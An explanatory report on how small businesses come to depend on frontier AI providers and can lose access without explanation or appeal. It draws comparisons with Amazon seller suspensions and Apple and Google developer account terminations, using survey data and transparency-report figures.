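# Small businesses that depend on frontier AI providers, and the risk of losing access without explanation or appeal

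## How small firms come to depend on an AI provider, and how access can be lost

Many small businesses now use artificial intelligence for part of their daily work. They use it to draft letters, answer customers, keep accounts and write software, and some sell products that would not function without it. The models belong to providers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that run AI models and sell access to them. Many small businesses want frontier models, the most capable available at a given time, which few companies can afford to make.

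The model stays on the provider's computers, so the provider can also end a business's access. It can suspend an account temporarily or terminate it permanently. A lockout is a business's loss of access to an AI service it relies on, through a decision it did not make. Some lockouts come with notice, an explanation and a working appeal. A lockout is unaccountable if the business gets no specific reason, no effective review or no remedy. Providers have serious grounds for acting fast and saying little, since some of the people they cut off are fraudsters or attackers, but the same procedure can also cut off a legitimate business, such as a letting agency.

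### Five ways to buy the same model

A hypothetical but ordinary letting agency with nine staff could use a single provider's model in five ways, and it would lose something different in each if it were locked out.

Dependence probably begins with an individual subscription. An employee pays about $20 a month for a chat assistant and claims it on expenses. Over a year she builds up several hundred conversations, a set of standing instructions (such as to use plain English and never promise a repair date) and a folder of uploaded templates, all in an account in her own name. Because the firm was never the customer, it may have no standing to complain if the provider closes the account.

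Then the owner moves everyone to a team plan. An administrator adds and removes staff, pays one bill and decides which outside tools the assistant can access. The agency connects its email, calendar and shared drive, and the staff put its rules on inspections and deposits into shared projects. The work is better organised, but one decision about the workspace can now interrupt the work of nine people at once.

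An API (application programming interface) account serves software instead of people. The firm's own program sends requests to the provider's model, and the provider usually bills by use. The agency hires a freelancer to build a website chatbot that answers tenants' questions at night. The agency accumulates engineering work: prompts that the freelancer rewrote dozens of times, code that expects replies in a certain format, and a file of test questions. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) describes the same division in OpenAI's range, where the company aimed ChatGPT at consumers and marketed GPT-4.1 to developers as backend infrastructure. If API access ends, tenants see the agency's chatbot fail.

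The agency could also reach the model through a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which rents out computing power and sells access to several providers' models. The agency would then pay the cloud company and deal with it in any dispute over the account. That may help if the model's maker has a complaint against the agency. But it also ties the model to everything else the agency rents there, so if the cloud account were suspended, the agency could lose its website and tenant database too.

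Last, the agency's property-management program has a button that drafts replies to tenants. The software company built the button on an AI provider's model. The agency has no contract with that provider and may not know which one it is. If the provider cuts off the software company, the button stops working, and the agency cannot appeal because the decision formally concerned the software company.

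### How many small firms use AI, and whose

The most frequent official count of AI use comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks and asks whether they used AI in any business function during the last two weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) averaged the six surveys up to 4 October 2026. Of firms with one to four employees, 23.3% answered yes, compared with 40.7% of firms with 250 or more. Firms with five to nine employees were slightly lower, at 21.1%. Numbers from before November 2025 are much lower and not comparable, because the Bureau then asked only about AI in "producing goods or services". In May 2026 the smallest firms were still under 20%, according to *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026). It also reported no significant change since December among firms with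 fewer than 20 employees, so most of the rise among them is recent.

Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, bases its headline rate on enterprises with at least ten employees, which leaves out most of the firms this report covers. Of the enterprises it does cover, 20% used AI in 2025, up from 8.1% in 2023, according to Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). The first national figures for 2026 vary widely. In Finland, 55% of enterprises used AI that spring, 17 percentage points more than a year earlier, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). In Latvia, the rate was 15.3% for small firms and 62.9% for large ones, according to *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026) by the country's statistics office, Centrālā statistikas pārvalde. Colajanni's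 *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (2026) found that small and medium-sized firms lagged behind larger ones in every European country it studied.

Other surveys give rates twice as high. A Federal Reserve survey found that nearly half of small American employers used AI "in some capacity", a looser definition than use in the past two weeks. PrincetonInfo's *Census Bureau* warns against comparing the two surveys, since they also cover different groups of firms. In Britain, *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*, by Bharier, Etheridge and Morais, reports that over half of the firms that answered a chambers of commerce survey in early 2026 used AI.

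How deeply a firm uses AI matters more for dependence than any of these rates. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* reports a 2026 survey of 1,320 British micro and small businesses in which 21% used AI regularly and just 6% had built it into daily work across the business. Most American adopters also make limited use of AI, with 57% using it in three or fewer business functions, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a supplement to the Census survey. A lockout today would inconvenience many small firms but halt only a few. Those few are more visible than their number suggests, though, because many firms use AI for customer service. It was the most common application in a Eurobarometer survey of small, medium and mid-sized EU companies, at 47% of those that used AI or automated management tools, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms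 embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026).

The best recent evidence of whose models small firms use comes from company spending. Ramp, an American firm that handles corporate cards and bills, tracks which of its business customers pay AI companies. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of them did by September 2026. Anthropic had become the provider that the largest number paid, while OpenAI had levelled off after years of growth and xAI was much smaller. The overall share is too high to apply to "all businesses", as the blog does, because Ramp's customers are not a random sample and the Census Bureau's national rate in May was 19.8%. The ranking of providers is probably more reliable than the overall share. British spending looks similar, with Anthropic ahead among small businesses and OpenAI not far behind,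 according to *UK small businesses are spending big on Anthropic* (Cawley, 2026).

Ramp's index leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software, such as the letting agency's reply button. Counting brands makes the market look more varied than it is. Bharier and colleagues found that most British users rely on generic tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues more generally that several competing models may still depend on one cloud company or one chip supplier.

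Few small firms seem to have a backup AI tool. *New data claims small businesses haven't expanded their use of AI* (Hale, 2026) reports that the average number of AI tools in use at small businesses rose only from 1.4 to 1.6 in three years. If that average covers only firms that use AI, then at least four in ten of them have a single tool, since every other firm has two or more. A second tool is also not always a substitute for the first, since a program that transcribes meetings, for example, can't replace a chatbot.

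### Why dependence shifts power

Moving to another provider takes money and time and lowers quality for a while, a combined burden that economists call the switching cost. Marciniak traces it to the data, workflows, security processes and staff skills that a customer has adapted to one supplier. Prompts add to the switching cost too. Afridi and colleagues list sensitivity to prompt wording among the weaknesses that persisted through every generation of OpenAI's GPT models, so instructions that work well on one model need testing again on the next.

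Suppose the letting agency pays $25 a month for each of nine seats, or $225 in total, and moving to another provider would cost $6,000 in staff time and freelancer's fees. Spread over the two years the owner plans ahead, that is $250 a month. If the provider doubled its price and a rival offered the old one, moving would save the agency $225 a month, so staying would still be slightly cheaper. The provider could let service, support or terms worsen by a similar amount before it lost the customer. Competition for firms that have not yet chosen a provider limits this, but it gives less protection to firms that have.

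A lockout is harsher than a price rise because the agency must switch providers all at once, at a time it did not choose, and without the saved conversations and shared projects that would have made the move easier.

The agency also has more at stake than the provider. At the same assumed price, the provider earns $2,700 a year from the agency. If each employee loses an hour a day without the assistant, at $30 an hour, the agency loses $270 a day, or $2,700 in ten working days. For the provider, two hours of a trained reviewer's time at $60 an hour would use up more than half of that month's revenue from the account. Even a provider acting in good faith can therefore give appeals little attention, because each one is worth little to it unless it counts the damage to its reputation when many customers tell the same story. The provider may also reasonably fear wrongly restoring an account more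 than wrongly refusing to, since the account could belong to someone running a fraud or an attack.

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman named the two things an unhappy customer can do: exit (leave) and voice (complain). A complaint carries more weight from a customer who might leave. That threat is weaker when switching providers is expensive or difficult. A ban removes it, because the provider has already given up the customer's money and loses nothing more by ignoring the complaint. The customer is left with whatever appeal the provider offers, publicity, and the law, and a small firm has less access to the last two than a large one.

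### What ends access

Providers have the most reason to cut off access quickly when they suspect misuse. They forbid uses such as fraud and writing malicious software, and they run automated checks for them. Waiting for a reply before acting gives an attacker more time, and explaining exactly which signal triggered the check helps other attackers avoid detection. But acting quickly and without explanation harms customers whose accounts are false positives, meaning legitimate accounts wrongly identified as breaking the rules. Even a very accurate check produces them. Suppose one account in a thousand is abusive, and a detector catches 99% of those while flagging only one legitimate account in a thousand. Among a million accounts, it would flag 990 abusive ones and 999 legitimate ones.

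Firms that have done nothing harmful with the model can still be locked out because of where they log in from or who they appear to be. Providers do not sell in every country, must obey sanctions, and may ask for proof of a user's identity or age. An owner who logs in from abroad or through a VPN can be mistaken for a customer in a blocked country. Two employees who share a login from different cities can make the account look stolen.

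Billing problems are easier to fix, such as an expired card, a disputed charge, or a payment that a bank's fraud filter blocked. Sometimes the provider's own software flags an account by mistake.

AI providers may compete with their own customers because they sell finished products as well as access to models. For example, a small company's coding assistant may run on a provider's API and compete with the provider's own. The provider can refuse to supply the company or supply it on worse terms, a practice economists call foreclosure.

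A government can order a provider to withdraw a model. The provider then has little more choice than its customers, and may be unable to tell them much.

Model retirement is the slowest cause of lost access. Providers withdraw old models as they release new ones, normally on a date announced in advance. The account stays open, but the chatbot that the freelancer tuned to the old model may answer worse on the new one, and the agency would then have to pay for the tuning again.

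An outage, unlike a lockout, is a technical failure that usually affects many customers at once. The provider wants service restored as much as they do, so no customer has to persuade anyone to restore it. A lockout affects particular accounts, or a particular model, and lasts until somebody changes a decision. The usual defences against an outage (waiting, retrying, keeping a second key to the same provider's API) don't help a firm that the provider has decided not to serve.

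### Four questions to ask of any lockout

A business that loses access needs much the same things whether the cause is a fraud alarm or a government order, so these different causes can still be compared.

1. Did anyone warn the business before access ended? A warning counts if it left time to correct the problem or copy out the data. An email that arrives together with the ban does not.
2. Did the business receive a specific reason? That means the rule and the facts, in what lawyers call a statement of reasons. "You violated our terms" names neither.
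3. Did someone able to reverse the decision review it? A form that produces an automatic refusal fails this test, and so does a sympathetic support agent with no authority over bans.
4. What did the business recover? Access is the obvious part. There are also its data, any prepaid money and the trade it lost in the meantime.

The definition of an unaccountable lockout deliberately leaves out whether the provider gave warning, because a provider that sees what looks like an attack in progress may be right to cut access first. It can still explain the decision afterwards, review it and correct any mistake. A lockout is not unaccountable if the provider does all of this within a day.

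Marciniak derives a similar test from human rights law, in which the risk is greatest when a service is important to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and effective review is unavailable. The first two conditions concern how much the customer depends on the provider. The four questions cover only the provider's conduct, so they need to be read alongside the firm's circumstances. An unexplained ban is a nuisance to an agency that uses AI for an occasional letter, but the same ban may put a company out of business if its only product runs on the model.

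The two sides of a dispute over lost access are rarely equally well documented. A customer who loses an account can publish the emails, while the provider may have evidence of misuse that it will not discuss publicly, to protect the customer's privacy or its own security. "No reason given" therefore often means that the customer says they received none.

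## Amazon sellers whose accounts were suspended

Small firms were losing access to Amazon's marketplace long before any depended on an AI model. Those suspensions are also better documented, in sources that include a congressional inquiry, a German competition case and Amazon's own regulatory reports.

Independent merchants made more than 60% of the sales in Amazon's store in 2025, and those in the United States averaged over $375,000 each, according to PPC Land's *75,000 Amazon sellers hit $1M in 2025 and AI made it possible*. Amazon collects the buyers' money, and it stores and ships many sellers' goods. A suspension can therefore cut a business off from its customers, its stock and money it has already earned.

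### From the automated flag to arbitration

A suspension often begins with an automated check. Amazon's systems run these checks when a seller registers, lists a product, changes important details or is due a payout, according to Amazon's *EU Store Transparency Report* (2024). Complaints from shoppers and brand owners can also start an investigation, as can a rival's attempt to frame the seller.

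Zac Plansky ran a weapons-accessory business with six employees and millions of dollars in sales. One August morning he found that a rifle scope that normally got one review a day had received 16 five-star reviews overnight, many of them about a different scope. *Dirty dealing in the $175 billion Amazon Marketplace* (Dzieza, 2019) reports that Plansky told Amazon about the reviews and most of them disappeared within days. Two weeks later he received an email accusing him of manipulating reviews, and Amazon removed his listings, according to Newser's *Forget the Police Amazon Court Is the One to Fear*. Fake five-star reviews work as sabotage because Amazon punishes sellers who buy them. Longreads (2019), quoting the same investigation, describes sellers using each of Amazon's crackdowns against one another.

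Amazon may also withhold the seller's money and quarantine stock in its warehouses. The seller usually has to write a "plan of action" to get the account back, explaining what went wrong, what they have done about it and how they will prevent a repeat. This suits a merchant who listed a prohibited product by mistake, but it is awkward for someone like Plansky, who says he did nothing wrong and has to guess what Amazon found. According to Newsio (2023), sellers could return only by admitting guilt and correcting the problem, or by providing enough evidence of their innocence.

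Longreads describes fixers who guide desperate sellers through Amazon's rules for a fee, and Newsio reports on illicit brokers who charged $200 to $400. American sellers averaged about $1,000 a day in sales in 2025, so even $400 would be less than half an average day's sales. Other sellers paid to learn why they had been suspended. One black-market firm offered, for $500, to ask its contacts inside Amazon, according to reporting quoted in Schneier on Security's *Amazon Is Losing the War on Fraudulent Sellers* (2019).

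The antitrust subcommittee of the US House Judiciary Committee reported in 2020 that sellers who wrote to Amazon's support service generally got automated replies, some unrelated to their case. One seller told the subcommittee that the only way to restore a lost income stream was to pay $6,000 a month for a dedicated representative, and that even this did not always work. The last resort was a "Jeff Letter", an email to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive. By then a seller could have gone weeks without funds or an account and lost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to the Online Merchants Guild, a trade association. The Online Merchants Guild (2020) told the subcommittee that most of its members have less than $1 million in revenue.

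After that, American sellers could turn to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a court. In 2020 Amazon's contract required every marketplace seller to use it. Jacob Weiss, the founder of the home-goods retailer OJ Commerce, told the subcommittee in February 2021 that he had "no choice" but to accept the clause, as PYMNTS reported. He had spent tens of thousands of dollars arbitrating one claim, which may not have concerned a suspension. He won but recovered only a fraction of what he had spent, according to Legal Reader. Amazon says it resolves the vast majority of seller disputes amicably, without arbitration.

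### Two sellers who told Congress what they lost

The founder of a company selling an infant product told the subcommittee that Amazon had mistakenly removed her listings at least six times. Each time they stayed down for two to three weeks, and she had to contact Seller Support at least 10 or 15 times before somebody there recognised the mistake. Someone able to reverse the decision eventually looked at each case, and she got her listings back. In total she lost at least 12 weeks of Amazon sales, and she doubted that the customers would return, since a parent who searches for a new brand and finds it gone is unlikely to try again.

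In September 2019 Amazon delisted 99% of one bookseller's inventory, much of which was in Amazon's warehouses. He asked for the books back, which would have let him sell them elsewhere. By July 2020 Amazon had returned only a small fraction of them and was still charging him for storage. When a member of Congress raised the case with Bezos that month, Bezos replied that this was "not the systematic approach" Amazon takes.

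The House Judiciary Committee does not give Amazon's reason for delisting the books, so we can't tell from its account whether the decision was correct. Amazon quarantines stock it suspects is counterfeit. Such a suspicion might justify holding the books for a while, but it would hardly justify charging their owner rent for ten months.

### How common are wrongful suspensions?

The subcommittee relied on interviews, written submissions, hearings and Amazon's internal documents. These sources are good evidence that Amazon suspended sellers without explanation and of how sellers experienced it, but they can't show how often it happened, because sellers with a grievance had the most reason to come forward. The subcommittee also suggested that Amazon's drive to automate work, which the company called "Hands off the wheel", might explain the poor support. The documents it quotes about this drive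 cover merchandising and productivity savings, not suspensions.

By Amazon's count, only 163 sellers began arbitration between 2014 and 2019, or about one for every 14,000 of the 2.3 million sellers active in 2020. The subcommittee concluded that sellers thought the process unfair and unlikely to help them. Amicable settlements could also explain the low number, as Amazon argues, but they are hard to reconcile with a black market in which sellers paid to learn what they had done wrong.

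There seems to be no survey of how often Amazon suspends honest sellers or for how long, but there is one of how many sellers depend on it. Jungle Scout, which sells software to Amazon merchants, found in 2020 that 37% of the sellers it surveyed earned income from Amazon alone. The subcommittee extrapolated from this to more than 850,000 sellers. Many of the published stories about suspensions come through consultants who sell help with appeals and so profit from sellers' fears. Chris McCabe, one of the subcommittee's sources on letters to Bezos, runs such a consultancy.

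There also appears to be no academic research on how a suspension affects revenue. The nearest estimate comes from *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2021), which studied drug dealers who moved to other sites after Evolution, a darknet market, disappeared. Cocaine sellers' prices were 12% lower afterwards, and the average seller lost an estimated $2,900 or $4,800 in revenue, depending on whether the calculation used reviews or imputed sales. These amounts don't indicate how much an Amazon seller would lose, but Amazon sellers who move to another marketplace also leave behind years of customer reviews.

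Since 2023 the EU's Digital Services Act has required Amazon to publish figures on how it polices its European store. In the second half of that year Amazon received 131,821 complaints and reversed 36,408 of its decisions, an overturn rate of about 28%. The median complaint took one day to resolve. These complaints cover everything from a removed photograph to a closed account, so the overturn rate for suspensions alone could be much higher or lower. Amazon also reported that 93% of its 33 million fully automated decisions were accurate, which implies about 2.3 million errors, many times the number of complaints. Many of those errors were probably trivial, but the gap suggests that a low number of complaints is weak evidence of accuracy.

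European sellers took only two disputes to independent mediation in those six months. Under Amazon's *Mediation Policy*, a seller must first go through the internal appeal, and the mediator's opinion does not bind either side. The mediator sided with Amazon in one case and partly with the seller in the other. Amazon did not follow the recommendation in the second case because the parties were still in litigation.

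### Why Amazon acts first and explains little

Amazon permanently blocked more than 250,000 seller accounts in 2018 and temporarily blocked over 30,000, according to Germany's competition authority (Bundeskartellamt, 2019). Amazon cited mainly fraud, but also counterfeiting and other infringements. Most of the accounts may well have belonged to people who would open another one. But if 1% of the permanent blocks were mistakes, Amazon shut out more than 2,500 legitimate businesses that year.

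Fraud on Amazon is a real problem, and acting quickly limits it. Amazon seized more than 15 million counterfeit products in 2025, according to Etemaad Daily's *Amazon blocks millions of fake reviews*. Since 2020 it has pursued more than 32,000 bad actors through lawsuits and criminal referrals, according to Retail Insider's *Amazon focused on protecting the shopping experience* (2026). In one case its AI warning system blocked infringing listings of a popular new product eight days before the brand's owner gave Amazon its intellectual property details. If Amazon had waited for each seller to reply, shoppers would have been buying fakes in the meantime. These are all Amazon's own figures, and they don't show how many honest sellers it caught by mistake.

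Some evidence also supports the worry that detailed reasons help fraudsters avoid detection. Schneier on Security describes black-market firms that sometimes bribed Amazon employees for internal documents and resold the contents at steep prices, which suggests that such information helps people manipulate the site. But secrecy didn't protect Plansky, because whoever planted the reviews evidently knew what would raise Amazon's suspicions.

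### A German case and a promise from Amazon

In November 2018 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, opened a case against Amazon after numerous complaints from sellers, including about opaque account closures and withheld or delayed payments. At the time, Amazon's terms gave it an unlimited right to close or block accounts immediately and without justification. The authority ended the case in July 2019 when Amazon agreed to change its contract for marketplaces around the world. The new terms took effect on 16 August, according to an Amazon notice to sellers quoted in EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Updates Seller Agreement after Scrutiny from Germany* (2019).

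Under the settlement, Amazon had to give 30 days' notice of an ordinary termination. It could still act at once when it blocked an account or terminated one for an alleged legal infringement, but it had to tell the seller and give reasons. Amazon had been exempt from nearly all liability, and it now accepted responsibility for major breaches of contract that it committed deliberately or through gross negligence, though a detector's error would often be neither. European sellers no longer had to sue in Luxembourg, a requirement that had discouraged smaller ones from suing at all. In *The German Amazon Marketplace Agreement Case*, the law firm Hausfeld questioned how much of this was new, pointing out that the 30-day rule mirrored the EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation.

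In November 2022, Amazon promised some sellers, under Account Health Assurance, that it would not deactivate their accounts as long as they worked with it to resolve any problem (EcommerceBytes, *New Amazon Seller Protection Praised but Exposes the Haves and Have Nots*, 2022). Sellers have 72 hours to respond once Amazon contacts them (Morton, *Amazon Account Health Assurance Protects Sellers From Deactivation*). To qualify, a seller must keep an account rating of at least 250 for six months, with no more than ten days below it, and have an emergency telephone number on file (Amazon, *Protect your account from deactivation with Account Health Assurance*).

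That gives established sellers a warning before a block, which the German settlement did not require. But it leaves out newcomers, such as the founder of a young brand, whom a sudden removal may hurt most. The rating depends partly on orders over the last 180 days, so a seasonal business can also fall below the threshold without breaking any rule. And Amazon can still deactivate an account immediately if it suspects fraud or other harmful activity, according to its *Account Health Assurance*. An honest seller mistaken for a fraudster, as Plansky says he was, would get no protection.

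No published figures show that either change reduced wrongful suspensions. The bookseller lost his listings a month after the new terms took effect, but those terms covered accounts, not individual products. In 2023 dozens of small businesses lost their accounts for allegedly selling stolen appliances. They said they had not knowingly sold stolen goods and that Amazon had given them limited evidence, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Sellers Say They Were Kicked Off Site*. Two pseudonymous sellers on Amazon's forum dismissed Account Health Assurance as a programme without substance, but their posts are only anecdotes.

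Amazon suspended 4.2 million accounts in the first half of 2023 and 0.7 million in the second half, according to Marks & Clerk's *Amazon's first EU Store Transparency Report*. Neither total separates sellers from other account holders, so the fall may be unrelated to how Amazon treats sellers. Judging that treatment would require the number of established sellers suspended each year and the share later reinstated, which Amazon presumably has.

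### Litigation and regulation in 2026

The largest current cases against Amazon concern prices and advertising rather than suspensions, so a suspended seller would gain little directly from a victory in any of them. A class action on behalf of about 288 million marketplace shoppers should go to trial in June 2027 (Levine, 2026, *Amazon Marketplace Antitrust Lawsuit, Explained*). Another suit won class status in November 2026 for eBay and Walmart buyers who blame Amazon's pricing policies for higher prices there (Morton, 2026, *Amazon Price Inflation Lawsuit Gains Class Action Status For eBay, Walmart Buyers*). The US Federal Trade Commission and 22 states have also sued, alleging that Amazon overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion (Law360, *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*).

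On 5 February 2026, Germany's Bundeskartellamt prohibited Amazon from influencing marketplace sellers' prices and imposed a €59 million penalty, according to Jones Day's *German Competition Authority Fines Amazon for Allegedly Influencing Prices of Third-Party Sellers*. Amazon may still act against excessive prices in exceptional cases, but it must tell sellers why it has made their offers less visible, according to PPC Land's *Germany bans Amazon from controlling third party seller prices on marketplace*. An offer that shoppers can't find may sell almost as little as one that Amazon has removed, so the decision extends the duty to give reasons to a milder kind of exclusion.

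A dispute in Chicago supports Amazon's fears about abuse. By October 2026, Amazon was trying to pause court-ordered transfers of money in more than a dozen trademark cases, each against large numbers of online sellers. It suspected that some of the lawsuits were a way to extract funds it had frozen for unrelated reasons, according to Law360's *Amazon Flags Possible Abuse In Chicago 'Schedule A' Suits*. It later told a judge that it had found videos in which an operator based in China described using lawsuits this way (Law360, *Amazon Says Chinese Videos Reveal TM Suit Payout Scheme*). If Amazon is right, fraudsters can use court orders to get frozen money released, and a company that has seen this will be slower to release an honest seller's money too.

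### Losing a sales channel and losing an input

A suspended Amazon seller may have nobody to sell to, because Amazon controls its access to customers. In 2020 Walmart's marketplace had 52,000 sellers, compared with Amazon's 2.3 million. A business banned by an AI provider usually loses something it uses to serve customers it already has. After a ban, the letting agency would still have its tenants, telephone and bank account, and its staff could write letters by hand while the owner signed up with another provider.

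Amazon has also cut firms off from technology they relied on. It bought Kiva, a robotics company whose customers included Gap, Staples and Walgreens, and in 2015 announced that it would stop servicing other firms, although Kiva had promised to keep supplying them. Many of those customers had spent $4 million to $6 million per warehouse to use the technology, according to the House Judiciary Committee. They kept their shoppers and stock but lost that investment. A software company that has built its product around one AI model risks the same kind of loss on a smaller scale.

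Amazon can hold a suspended seller's goods and sales revenue, while an AI provider holds at most some prepaid credit, along with the customer's conversations, instructions and files. Files are easier to protect than goods in a warehouse because a business can copy them beforehand. But an AI customer may find it harder to prove its innocence. A seller accused of dealing in counterfeits can send its supplier's invoices, whereas an AI customer accused of misuse may have to explain the purpose of a prompt it can no longer see.

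The AI provider also has less to lose than Amazon from wrongly suspending a customer. In 2020 Amazon took an average of 30% of each marketplace sale, according to an estimate quoted by the subcommittee. On sales of $375,000 that would be $112,500 a year, about 40 times the $2,700 the letting agency would pay for its nine seats. Amazon may keep part of that income when another merchant sells the same product, but the gap is still large. If sellers worth that much to Amazon received form replies, a nine-seat customer has little reason to expect better from an AI provider.

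## App developers removed from the Apple and Google stores

App developers depend on Apple and Google much as marketplace sellers depend on Amazon. They reach nearly all their customers through the App Store on iPhones and Google Play on most Android phones, and each company decides who may publish in its store.

### One account, every app

A firm publishes its apps, updates them and collects its earnings through a developer account. If Apple or Google objects to one app, the developer can often fix and resubmit it while its other apps stay on sale. Apple rejected about 2.1 million submissions in 2025 and approved 387,087 after an earlier rejection, according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*.

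When a store terminates a developer's account, the firm loses its whole business on that store. Google removes all of the developer's apps, including any that broke no rules, and the developer loses their users, statistics and ratings. The developer is also barred from publishing new apps or registering again. iPhone developers have almost no way around a termination, because even the rival app stores that EU law now allows carry only apps from developers with an Apple account.

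Google often increases penalties in steps. Repeated removals can lead it to suspend an app, each suspension counts as a strike against the developer's account, and several suspensions can lead Google to terminate the account. A developer who goes through all these steps has had plenty of warning. But Google can also terminate an account for a single serious violation, such as malware or fraud, and then close "related" accounts, whose owners may have had no warning.

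### Banned for someone else's violation

The stores have good reason to look for related accounts, because registering with Google Play costs only $25 and a banned scammer could otherwise open a new account the next day. But honest firms also have links to other people's accounts, because they hire freelancers, share offices and buy apps from each other. If the letting agency's freelancer also built it an app for tenants, and Google later banned his personal account over a game he had made for someone else, Google could remove the agency's app too.

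Raya Games, a game studio, lost its Google Play account in a similar way. An employee who left in March 2019 kept advising the studio about a single app, which it later withdrew from the store. In December 2021 Google apparently terminated his personal account for "multiple policy violations", and then the studio's, according to *Google terminated a company’s Play Store account*. The studio had to work out the connection itself. Google restored its account after the studio's complaint spread on Reddit. Raya Games said afterwards that it should not have needed a social media campaign, and that other small businesses might not get the same chance. These details come largely from the studio. Google's system had found a real link, since the former employee had kept access to that one app, but it was a mistake to close the studio's account because of it.

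Other developers have published the notice they received, which cites prior violations "by this or associated, previously-terminated Google Play Developer accounts". The notice doesn't specify who committed the violation, which account Google means or which rule was broken. In *Account is terminated for unknow reason* (2023), a post on Google's help forum, a game developer with eight years' experience describes putting everything into a new company and its puzzle game. Google terminated the account when the developer tried to release the game for testing. Another developer, in *Google banned developer account*, spent six months on a first game, which Google deleted after about 20 days on sale. According to the post, this developer had only ever had one account and appealed without success.

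Neither story can be checked, and a repeat offender might well tell the same one. Naming the other account could help offenders avoid detection and expose a third party's affairs, but a developer can't disprove a link without knowing what it is. If these two developers were innocent, their removals were fully unaccountable lockouts.

Apple terminated 428,487 developer accounts in 2022. A footnote in its *2022 App Store Transparency Report* states that the most common reason was a connection with other terminated accounts. The 2025 report has no such footnote, so it isn't clear whether this is still the most common reason.

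### What the yearly figures count

Apple publishes yearly totals for terminations, appeals and restored accounts. The 2024 totals below come from iClarified (2025), and the rounded 2023 figure comes from Pixel Envy's *Apple Gets Its Annual Fraud Prevention Headlines*. Google announces each year how many accounts it banned, but not how many appeals it received. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers* collects three years of these announcements.

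| Year | Apple: accounts terminated | Apple: appeals | Apple: accounts restored | Apple: overturn rate | Google: accounts banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 428,487 | 3,338 | 159 | 4.8% | – |
| 2023 | about 118,000 | – | – | – | 333,000 |
| 2024 | 146,747 | 8,132 | 225 | 2.8% | 158,000 |
| 2025 | 193,035 | 10,127 | 499 | 4.9% | over 80,000 |

The overturn rates are approximate, because an appeal decided in one year may concern a termination from the year before. They also don't measure how often Apple removes developers by mistake, because Apple sometimes restores developers who broke the rules and have promised to improve, and some innocent developers presumably lose their appeals or never appeal.

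It is hard to tell from Apple's categories who these developers were. Apple put 192,702 of the 2025 terminations, or 99.8%, under "fraud", a single clause of its developer agreement. That category could include both a gang selling fake subscriptions and a studio that once shared an office with one.

The totals also mix working businesses with accounts that never published anything. In 2022 Apple terminated 428,249 accounts under the fraud clause and removed 32,009 apps under it. Even if each of those apps came from a different developer, more than nine in ten of the accounts had no app in the store to lose. By 2025 terminations had fallen by more than half, but the number of apps removed for fraud had nearly tripled, to 90,608, and the number of appeals had tripled too. Apple may therefore be closing more accounts that somebody was using, even though total terminations have fallen. That could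 mean better detection of active fraudsters or more harm to legitimate firms, and the figures don't show which.

Apple's European *DSA Transparency Report* (2025) lists nearly nine million terminated accounts in the first half of 2025, a count that combines developers, customers and advertisers. Apple cited the fraud clause for developers in only 11,574 of all the measures it took in that period, so nearly all of those accounts must have belonged to customers. In the first half of 2026, Apple received 370 complaints about closed or suspended accounts and reversed eight decisions, or 2.2%, with a median wait of 503 hours, about three weeks. When people complained about decisions to remove or hide content, Apple fully or partly reversed 32% of those decisions, according to PPC Land.

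Google's overturn rates also differ between categories. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) counts 6,445 account restrictions on Google Play in the first half of 2025. After complaints, Google reversed 7,179 decisions about the store and upheld 17,513, an overturn rate of 29%, but it doesn't separate closed accounts from removed apps. The overturn rate was only 7% in another category, made up largely of people whom Google had shut out of all its products. For a business, that could mean losing its email and access to Google's AI models as well as its apps.

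Stores may take more care before closing an account than before removing an app. But a developer can also fix a faulty app and show the result, whereas it has little evidence to offer a reviewer who thinks the developer is someone else.

Developers have done slightly better through a complaint channel meant for businesses. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* covers complaints that developers made under the EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation. Apple received 211 of them between July 2020 and July 2025 and reversed 22 decisions, about 10%. In the latest year it reversed five of 48. One reversal concerned a removed app, and the other four went to developers who persuaded Apple while it was still considering termination. None restored an account that Apple had already terminated.

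### Malware, scams and repeat offenders

Both companies argue that strict enforcement protects customers and honest developers. Besides terminating accounts, Apple (2026) rejected more than 138,000 developer enrolments in 2025, and it calculates that it prevented over $2.2 billion in fraudulent transactions that year. The complaints it turned down included cases of fake reviews, subscription scams and apps that changed their function after approval. Google blocked 1.75 million apps in 2025 for breaking its policies, and says it tries to prevent harms including malware, financial fraud and hidden subscriptions. Malware can spread quickly, so the case for acting first is at least as strong here as on Amazon.

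The companies also say that people are involved. Google (2026) told Britain's competition authority that automated systems screen every app and pass potential violations that need human judgement to trained reviewers, who have no business role in the store. Many developers had told the authority that Google gave clearer reasons for rejecting an app than Apple did, but their comments concerned app review, not how Google decides that two accounts are linked.

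Apple says that software alone never removes an app or restricts an account. PPC Land calculates that Apple's 687 European moderators averaged about 17,000 measures each in the first half of 2026. That would leave about three and a half minutes per decision if they did nothing else. They probably handle many obvious cases in bulk, which is sensible for fake customer accounts but riskier when a developer's livelihood is at stake.

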